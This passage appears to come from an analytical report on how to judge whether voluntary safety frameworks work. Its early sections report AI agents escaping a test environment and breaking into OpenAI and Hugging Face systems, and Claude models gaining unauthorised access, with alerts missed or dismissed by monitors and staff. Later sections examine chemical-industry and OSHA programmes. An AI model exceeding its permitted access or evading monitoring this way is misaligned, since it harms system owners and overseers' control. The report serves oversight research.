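The best candidate for a smoking gun is a rule that OpenAI added after making the finding. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, beyond the training and tests that the general rule already covered. Astra had played no part in the intrusion, so if the intrusion had been OpenAI's only reason, it would have been strange to introduce a rule for Astra alone at that moment. The assessment of Astra seems to have led to the Astra rules, and the intrusion seems to explain most of the rest.

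Even so, this distinguishes the effect of the test result from that of the intrusion, but doesn't show whether the framework made a difference. A developer with no framework might have reacted the same way to the same alarming scores. Settling the question would take internal records, such as minutes showing that managers wanted to continue and that a safety group stopped them by pointing to the threshold. OpenAI does report that its measures are burdensome. Monitoring, for example, takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors. Such burdens make it less likely that the measures were for show, but a company can accept them for reasons other than its framework.

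### Harm under a framework

OpenAI had operated under its Preparedness Framework for two and a half years when, during a test of how well several models could hack, the agents escaped an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its first disclosure, OpenAI promised a review with two of its safety bodies under the framework. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

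OpenAI says it had good safeguards, but they did not cover these tests. It had deliberately reduced the models' protections to measure what the models could do. Its monitors, which already watched many training runs and most internal coding work, were not running during them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A week later, the company went further and claimed that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the incident.

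The rival explanation focuses more on how people handled the warnings they had. An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On this explanation, better monitors would have given the same staff more alerts to dismiss. OpenAI accepts that poor escalation contributed, and it now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

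To weigh the two explanations, outsiders would need to run July's production safeguards on the original logs, without tuning them in hindsight, and see how staff handled each earlier warning. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Both missed warnings came earlier. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company and may learn more.

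On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were again running without cyber safeguards for a test, and that a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had given them internet access. On this account, the main fault was in the set-up. The office of Texas congressman Rep. Casar wrote to the company and drew attention to detection instead. The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted to a similar failure. A complete log of any alerts Anthropic's systems raised between April and July would show whether the company could have found the incidents unprompted.

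Case reports like these can refute a claim of adequacy. For example, a single escape disproves a developer's claim that its controls contain dangerous models during testing. Anthropic's incidents are also evidence against relying on its audits, since the company acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Single incidents can also show how a risk arises. Frameworks call for tests of dangerous capabilities, and developers remove some of a model's safeguards to learn the most it can do. A required test can thus create a hazard, which few people would find by reading the framework. The contractor conversations at Anthropic fit a related pattern, because the company had concentrated its protection on the public product and the gap was again outside it.

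Like other case reports, the incidents can't be used to estimate a rate or an average effect. OpenAI might have had more break-ins without a framework, or fewer if it had never run the tests. For much the same reason, drug regulators don't accept isolated case reports as proof that a medicine works. Airlines and nuclear operators do learn from single events, but mainly by collecting many of them.

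### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A framework can also fail if the company changes it before it constrains anyone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

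Anthropic published an unusually frank review of the earlier versions at the same time. It counted the stronger safeguards for Opus 4, built at reasonable cost, among the successes. It also credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. The claim about competitors passes the hoop test on timing, but the UK government was asking companies for such policies in the same months, so there were at least two possible causes. Correspondence from inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show which mattered.

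The failures in Anthropic's review bear more directly on evidence. The company had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about risk, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had only a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

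Anthropic said it also made the change because national governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped and because one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody can yet secure model weights against the most capable state attackers. The company separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, rather than weaken the definitions of the highest levels so that it could comply. Version 3.0 replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. It also requires a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, an outside review of that report, though none of the models at the time met the conditions for a review.

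Anthropic's admission of failure is also its justification for giving up a demanding promise, so it may not be more credible than a boast. The less flattering explanation is that the promise was about to constrain Anthropic while rivals carried on, and the company chose to protect its market position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The two explanations overlap, because Anthropic says that acting alone had become too hard. They differ on timing. If internal assessments from that winter showed that a model in training would soon need safeguards the company didn't have, the old policy would have required a pause and the revision removed that requirement. If no such model was in sight, the change had little immediate effect.

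On either reading, a voluntary promise may no longer be in force when its condition is met. But the promise may not have been necessary for a pause. Six months after dropping it, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks because of the summer's incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. This pause was partial and temporary, and it came after something had gone wrong, whereas the old policy was supposed to stop the company beforehand.

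### The missing denominator

If a developer publicises four occasions on which its framework led to stronger safeguards, readers cannot tell whether four occasions called for them or forty. The developer also chooses which cases to publicise. Counts of harms can be incomplete in the same way. Anyone counting Anthropic's break-ins on 29 July 2026 would have found none, although there had been at least three.

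Test results are just as incomplete. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, so the public mostly depends on what developers choose to report about themselves. For Chinese developers, we can at least compare the number of published results with the number of models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine companies and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had a result at or before launch. The companies may have tested many more models privately, so 3.6% is the publication rate and only a lower bound on the testing rate.

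A better approach starts with a list of known problems and checks what became of each. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this for problems that outsiders had found. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

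Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

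Developers did not necessarily ignore 86% of the serious problems, because several kinds of response look the same from outside as doing nothing. A company may fix a flaw quietly because describing the fix would help attackers. It may have found the flaw itself before the outside report arrived and see no reason to give credit, or have corrected it in the next model as part of a broader change. It may also have investigated and decided, rightly or wrongly, that the finding did not matter in real use.

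The true response rate could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if developers did nothing about the 154 findings, to 100%, if they acted privately on all of them. If they acted privately on half, the rate is 57% (102 of 179 significant findings). The study measures how often the public can verify a response, and 14% is a poor result. The Seoul commitments allow exceptions to openness for risk and commercial secrecy, but it is hard to believe that those exceptions cover the other 86% of cases.

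Anthropic has publicly thanked the American and British government testing institutes for work that "materially improved the security of our systems". Such credit makes it more likely that the outside finding mattered, but it doesn't establish that the company would otherwise have missed the flaw, or that the repair worked.

The Belfer study also does not compare developers that had frameworks with developers that did not. Its data might allow a similar comparison, since the earliest reports came out six months before Anthropic published the first framework. Researchers could check whether each developer's rate of public response rose after it adopted a framework. They would have to account for changes in how much companies publish generally, and with 25 responses spread over several developers, they could detect only a very large effect.

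The list of problems is selective because it contains only what evaluators published. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to leave out or soften a damaging result.

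Developers could make most of this checkable with modest effort. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in fields such as food, drugs, energy and finance. For evaluators who work inside a developer, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests more specifically that the developer answer each assessment in writing, listing the recommendations it plans to adopt, who is responsible for each and by when. Where the findings are too sensitive to publish, the evaluator could still disclose that a review took place, its purpose and its dates, so that outsiders could at least count the reviews. If the same evaluator repeated the original test after the deadline, outsiders would learn whether the developer had fixed the problem as well as whether it had promised to.

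## Chemical plants: comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members

Economists have compared the harm from American chemical plants whose owners belong to the industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, with the harm from plants whose owners don't. Nobody has made this comparison for AI developers with and without frameworks. Responsible Care resembles a frontier safety framework in several ways, and the federal government publishes yearly figures on the toxic chemicals that plants release, whether or not their owners belong to the programme.

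### What members promised

The main trade association of the US chemical industry, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company had a reason to want its competitors to improve. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the association also hoped to avoid costly government intervention.

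Every member of the association had to take part in the programme. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning, but they don't set standards for how much a company emits. The pollution code asks for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and leaves the amount to the company. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

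Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. A board member described the association's approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

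King and Lenox thought the programme could either improve or worsen its members' performance. Chief executives might embarrass one another into doing better, and engineers might swap useful methods. But a company with a poor record could also join to look respectable and then make less effort, because membership made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

### Members improved more slowly

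Since 1987, American factories that handle more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used this register to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the voluntary programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members ran about a third of the plants.

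The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year. Each plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate, and a firm's score was the average over its plants.

The firms that belonged to the programme in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members, and more of their business was in chemicals. They also worked in more polluting branches of the industry and emitted more than expected for their size and branch.

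To estimate the programme's effect, King and Lenox first compared members with non-members, adjusting for these differences. Members' scores improved more slowly. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes, but too large to attribute to chance.

Firms can also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how well they are managed. The second model therefore compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any difference between firms that stays constant. In this model the programme had no statistically significant effect. The table gives both sets of results, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean members improved more slowly.

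| Comparison | Estimated effect on yearly improvement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, against other firms | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Firms, against themselves | −0.070 | −0.148 to +0.008 |
| Plants, against other plants | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants, against themselves | −0.009 | −0.050 to +0.032 |

The second model estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, because a firm that was a member throughout provides no evidence of how it would have performed as a non-member. The estimated slowdown for firms was larger in this model, but the margin of error nearly tripled, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that membership had no effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

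The register also gave them three years of data from before the programme started. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, but most of the acceleration after 1989 came from companies outside Responsible Care. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, and the difference was significant even when each firm was compared with itself. Without this comparison, a supporter could easily have credited the programme with the industry-wide fall.

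Other explanations are more favourable to the programme. It may have drawn public attention to the companies that stayed out, and their improvement would then be a benefit of the programme, even though it makes members look worse in the comparison. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, or had fewer cheap improvements left to make.

### Learning from a firm's other plants

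Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They doubted some of the data behind the earlier study, because King and Lenox had estimated plant sizes for most years from a production ratio that companies report inconsistently to the register. If a plant's output fell by 20%, the company might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

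Their main concern was self-selection, which they addressed using the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. In their example, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to pay for that cleanup anyway, joining Responsible Care would now cost it less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

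Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for many influences on membership from outside the plant, including strict federal rules on air pollution from the firm's other plants and the kinds of neighbourhood those plants were in. Economists call such influences instrumental variables. They used these to predict which plants would be members, then checked whether plants with a higher predicted chance of membership polluted less than similar plants with a lower one. A plant's own problems do not affect this prediction, so they should not distort the result.

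The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana by some route other than membership. Suppose Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process for the New Jersey plant and then install it in Louisiana. The estimate of Responsible Care's effect would then include that improvement. The researchers found no sign of such a problem in their statistical tests, but no test can rule it out.

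Firms with only one plant have no other plants from which to predict membership, so for the full sample the researchers used other predictors, such as whether the firm had been a member the year before or had belonged to the association before the programme existed. These predictors are less convincing, because whatever made a firm join last year probably still affects its pollution this year.

In the main estimate, members' plants had 5% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants outside the programme. The 95% range ran from 2% less to 12% more, so the result is consistent with no effect but makes a useful reduction unlikely. Without the correction for self-selection, members' plants appeared to pollute about a quarter more. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that firms that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, perhaps as a substitute for reducing it.

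The abstract of their working paper also reports that members raised their pollution by 7 to 9% relative to similar non-members. These estimates come from versions of the model that let the effect vary over time, and they are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The published version, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants and reports a much larger average rise of 15.9%, or 15.1% for pollution intensity (pollution relative to plant size). The estimate changed too much between versions to be treated as precise. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

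A company might join a voluntary programme and then do little, because membership can bring benefits even if the programme does not reduce pollution at all. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Membership may have helped companies' reputations too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry formed a new self-regulatory body.

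### How members' pollution could fall faster without the programme's help

A footnote in the working paper seems to contradict its conclusion. Between 1990 and 2000, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at the others. Over ten years, that compounds to a fall of about 72% for members and 23% for non-members. On their own, these figures suggest that Responsible Care was very successful.

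Gamper-Rabindran and Finger don't explain the gap, but the two groups of plants in their data were quite different. The average member plant had 264 employees, compared with 102 at the average non-member, and polluted about three times as much per employee. Its owner had about 17 plants, compared with about four for non-members. Heavy polluters often have more cheap ways to cut pollution, and federal rules forced many of them to cut it whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme.

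An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose heavy polluters cut their pollution by 14% a year and light polluters by 2%, whether or not they are members.

| | Heavy polluters (cutting 14% a year) | Light polluters (cutting 2% a year) | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 82% of plants | 18% of plants | 11.8% |
| Non-members | 5% of plants | 95% of plants | 2.6% |

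The programme does nothing in this example, yet the averages match the real ones. Even if membership reduced each member's annual cut by one percentage point, members would still average 10.8% a year, far ahead of non-members. Comparing heavily polluting members with heavily polluting non-members, and light polluters with light polluters, would reveal the harm. The adjusted comparison does something similar for many characteristics at once, and uses the pushes from other plants to account for characteristics that nobody measured.

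A few extreme plants may also account for part of the gap. In this sample, the standard deviation of pollution per employee is ten times the mean. If one very dirty plant installs new equipment, the average for members can drop sharply even if most members do nothing. King and Lenox's data are consistent with this. When they gave each firm's percentage change equal weight, membership had almost no correlation with the yearly reduction in emissions (−0.005). However, their data ended in 1996 and measured total emissions.

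### A better result for accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

Before adjustment, members had a higher accident rate than non-members. Slides on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Adjustment turned this apparent harm into a benefit, whereas for pollution it had removed an apparent benefit.

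To adjust for self-selection, the researchers again used the federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that must cut these pollutants anyway can join Responsible Care more cheaply, but the equipment it installs to cut them, such as an incinerator for waste gases, should have little effect on whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

The size of the estimated benefit is doubtful. The estimate implies that members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants each year without the programme, nearly four times the rate for non-members. Members do run more hazardous plants, but that is a very large difference. When the researchers instead matched members to non-members with similar measured characteristics, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching can't correct for unmeasured hazards, so this figure may be too low. In the slides, the main result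 is significant only at the 10% level, and the result for fatal accidents isn't significant at all. These results are moderate evidence that the programme prevented some accidents, but weak evidence of how many.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the results for accidents and pollution differ because companies face different costs and benefits in reducing each. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent some accidents by being more careful, with help from workers who want to stay safe. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the register, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them. The programme was also a response to Bhopal, so plant managers may have taken its safety codes more seriously than its pollution code.

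### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" to impose penalties, as a government regulator did for the nuclear industry's institute. The chemical association later adopted part of this idea by making outside certification compulsory. It announced the requirement in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Accredited auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

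The change applied to all members at once, and a company could avoid the audit only by leaving. This left much less room for self-selection than the original decision to join. Researchers could therefore compare how results changed after 2005 for members and for other companies.

In the published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. The accident result is weaker evidence that certification failed, because the sample may have included few accidents. If they were about as common as in the earlier study, the roughly 10,000 plant-year observations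 would have included only 100 to 150 accidents, and a modest improvement could easily have been missed.

The 2013 draft shows how a simpler analysis could have reached the opposite conclusion. After certification began, the gap in average emissions between members' plants and other plants narrowed by about 58,000 pounds, a highly significant result. But members' plants had emitted more to begin with, and equal percentage cuts narrow such a gap even if auditing has no effect. For example, if one plant emits 200,000 pounds and another emits 50,000, a 20% cut at both narrows the gap by 30,000 pounds. When Vidovic and colleagues compared percentage changes instead, members had done no better on average, although there were hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010.

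The draft also counted companies as members only if they had stayed in the programme and obtained the certificate. This excluded any company that quit to avoid an audit, which probably made certification look better than it was.

One likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors certified a company's process for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, without requiring any particular level of emissions. Another likely reason is that by 2002 the law covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things. Certification also tested only part of King and Lenox's suggestion, because the outside auditors had no power to punish anyone.

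Certification may work better in other programmes. The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies of that standard the most systematic, and both found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones did.

### What carries over to AI developers

These studies depended on data that AI researchers don't have. They covered thousands of plants, with more than 100 member firms and over 1,000 non-members, and every plant above the reporting threshold had to disclose its emissions each year. About a dozen AI developers have frameworks, and there is no public register of harm from AI. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and even in their study too few firms changed membership status to allow a precise estimate.

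The method that uses a firm's other plants would also be hard to apply to AI developers. It assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly change another, but a developer's models share staff, training methods and safeguards, so a fix for one model often reaches the rest. A suitable comparison group would be hard to find too. The chemical researchers could look for a non-member's plant of similar size in the same branch of the industry, whereas DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, differ from OpenAI in size, country and how freely they release their models' weights.

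The warning about self-selection does apply to AI. If a gap as wide as 11.8% versus 2.6% can appear without any benefit from the programme, the higher scores of Frontier Model Forum members are very weak evidence that the Forum changed their behaviour.

The contrast between pollution and accidents suggests that a framework could work for some risks and fail for others. A developer suffers much of the harm if someone steals its model weights or an agent damages its systems, but it may suffer little if a stranger misuses its model to harm someone else. By analogy with the chemical plants, frameworks might do better on the first kind of risk, although nobody has tested this. If they do, evidence that developers have become more secure would be weak evidence that they have reduced misuse.

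The certification studies are a reason to ask what an AI auditor checks. A certificate that a developer has a risk-management process would resemble the chemical industry's certificate, which did not measurably reduce emissions. To find out whether AI audits work better, researchers would need records of harm that start before the audits and include unaudited developers. The chemical register had both features only because the law required every large plant to report, whether or not its owner had joined the voluntary programme.

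## Workplaces: a programme judged by its members' injury rates

The American government also runs a voluntary safety programme for individual workplaces and collects yearly injury rates from the members. Officials have judged the programme by comparing those rates with the average for each member's industry. This comparison is much weaker than the one economists made for Responsible Care, because a workplace needs a low injury rate to join.

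### How the programme works

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, started the Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. An employer applies for a single site. OSHA staff then visit for about four days to interview workers, check injury records and assess the site's system for finding and controlling hazards. Members get public recognition and relief from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious accident or a formal worker complaint. Nearly all members belong to the top tier, Star, where OSHA repeats its review every three to five years.

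The injury rates count injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Until 2008, a site's three-year average rate had to be below the latest average for its industry. OSHA then relaxed the rule by letting a site compare its latest yearly rate with the industry average from any one of the last three years. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because OSHA gave its regional offices recruitment targets.

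### What auditors found in 2009

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme after this expansion. Its report, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), states that OSHA had set no goals or measures for the programme's performance and had never compared members' injury rates with those of similar sites outside the programme.

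GAO randomly sampled 184 sites and compared the injury rates they reported with the rates OSHA staff noted on their visits. Data were available for only 57% of the sample, and the figures disagreed at 35% of those sites. One site had reported no injuries when its actual rate was 1.7.

In 2007, 12% of members had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Even if every site were careful, some would have high rates by chance, so the 12% alone does not show that the programme was failing. But OSHA's national office did not check whether regional staff had acted on high rates, and one site stayed in the Star tier after its rates had exceeded its industry's average in four earlier years. GAO also looked at the 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them, including one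 with three separate deaths, stay in the programme until their next scheduled review.

OSHA had commissioned one study of the programme's effectiveness, from the polling firm Gallup. Simon, Wells and Abraham (2005) invited 834 member sites to fill in an online questionnaire. 283 sites completed it and another 97 answered part of it, for a response rate of 46%. If sites with good results were more likely to answer, the survey would make the programme look more effective than it was. The researchers did not verify the sites' injury data or measure other influences on injury rates. Two-thirds of their report was about how members mentored other workplaces and promoted the programme. GAO concluded that the findings could not demonstrate the programme's effectiveness.

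### OSHA's defence of injury rates

OSHA officials accepted that the study was flawed but told GAO they had no plans for another. Members consistently reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, and the officials considered this the best measure of the programme's effectiveness. Three years later, OSHA's second-in-command still described members' low rates as the most obvious evidence of success (Barab, 2012, *Statement of Jordan Barab*).

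The officials had good reason to want injury rates in any evaluation. OSHA exists to reduce injuries, and injury rates measure that harm directly, whereas most scores for AI developers count practices or promises. An evaluation that counted safety meetings instead of injuries would have been worse.

However, the sites report their own injury rates and have reasons to keep them low. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. Barab described companies that offered workers a pizza party or a raffle if nobody had a reportable injury for a set period. OSHA told members in 2011 to drop such schemes, and it expelled a few that refused.

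The national figures were unreliable too. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) compared the rates in OSHA's national records with those in its visit reports for 63 sites. The two rates differed by half or more at 38 of the sites (60%). The auditors did not choose these sites at random, so the share for the whole programme may differ. OSHA had used the same national records to tell Congress that members' rates were 52% below average.

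### Why members' low rates prove little

Even accurate rates could not show that the programme works. If it admits only sites with below-average injury rates, its members will tend to have below-average rates whether or not it prevents any injuries. This is called selection on the outcome, because the programme chooses members by the same measure officials later use to judge it. A certificate for AI developers would have this flaw if it required a clean incident record.

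Some sites qualify because they have always been safer than their competitors, and others because they were lucky. A site that has just had an unusually good or bad year will probably have a more ordinary one next, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose an industry has 100 equally dangerous sites with 100 workers each. Each year, every site has an even chance of two injuries or six, so the average is four. Two programmes recruit from these sites, and neither has any effect on injuries. One admits the 50 sites that had two injuries this year. The other admits the 50 that had six, perhaps because an accident worried their managers.

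| Sites | Average injuries in the year before joining | Average injuries in the year after joining |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that joined after a good year | 2 | 4 |
| The 50 that joined after a bad year | 6 | 4 |
| All 100 | 4 | 4 |

The first programme seems to have doubled its members' injuries, and the second seems to have cut them by a third. The first programme can also truthfully announce, on the day it admits its members, that their latest injury rate is 50% below the industry average.

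A longer record reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. If the first programme had admitted sites whose three-year average was below four, its new members would have averaged three injuries a year, 25% below the industry average. Their average would still have returned to four after admission. OSHA's 2008 change, which let sites qualify on a single year's rate, therefore increased the role of luck in admission.

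The Gallup figures show a similar rise. Sites averaged 2.94 injuries per 100 workers in the year before they joined and 3.73 in the year after, an increase of 27%. Regression to the mean could explain this, but so could differences in the data. The earlier rates came from the sites' answers and the later ones from OSHA, and the two sets of rates did not cover exactly the same sites.

The average injury rate fell from 6.36 to 2.94 in the years before joining, as sites prepared their applications. A supporter might cite this decline as evidence for the programme, and Simon and colleagues attributed it to better safety systems. But part of the fall may come from a change in which sites answered, since only 66 supplied a rate for the earlier year, compared with 225 for the later one.

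The Berkeley economist David Levine explained a deeper problem with this argument to a House subcommittee. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the programme's methods, which in his example have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by chance and others have more, but only those with fewer can join. The members' records then show a decline that began when they adopted the methods. A fair evaluation would have to include the firms that tried and failed to qualify.

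Members that joined long ago still have low injury rates, probably not through luck, since good luck rarely lasts for years. The programme may have helped them, they may always have been safer, or they may report fewer of their injuries. Sites can also lose their membership if their rates stay high, so selection continues after they join. Comparing members with the industry average cannot separate these explanations.

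### Inspections chosen by lottery

Regression to the mean also makes it hard to judge inspections. Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, and Levine notes that injury rates usually fall soon after a spike anyway. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's safety regulator selected some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in a paper in *Science*, used this random selection to estimate the effects of inspections.

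They studied 409 randomly inspected firms, each with a single site and at least ten employees. They paired each one with an uninspected firm from the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when there were several candidates, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. They used data from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep more complete injury logs, which can make an inspection appear to have caused injuries when it only caused more of them to be recorded.

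Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The reduction seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms, but could not rule out all harm. The 95% range for employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, and the range for sales from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The regulator selected firms at random, but the researchers could not choose their comparison group that way. CLEAR, a Labor Department service that rates the quality of evidence, notes in its review of the paper that they didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn the firms, so they looked for similar firms among all those without an inspection. Some of these may also have been randomly selected, because inspectors had some discretion to skip a firm. CLEAR therefore classed the study as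 nonexperimental and its evidence as moderate. It was still confident that inspections caused at least part of the reduction in injuries, since injuries in the two groups had been at similar levels and moving in the same direction beforehand.

A later study of federal inspections used a lottery to choose both the workplaces to be inspected and the comparison group. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, it covered 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces that OSHA drew for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than the comparison group, over the year of the draw and the next three. The result is significant at the 7% level, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

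OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had drawn and 24% of the others within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike and shrank the measured effect. Dividing the 3% reduction by the 56-point difference in inspection rates roughly corrects for this and gives a reduction of about 5% per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, reports a 9% reduction over five years. The 3% figure is the safer guide because the researchers had fixed the analysis behind it in advance, but both estimates suggest that inspections prevent some injuries.

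A regulator that can't inspect everyone can choose by lottery, which gives it a fair comparison between those it inspects and those it doesn't as part of its ordinary work. (A lottery for audits of AI developers would have far fewer organisations to draw from.) However, Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, instead of choosing at random. The random inspections allowed them to estimate which workplaces those were.

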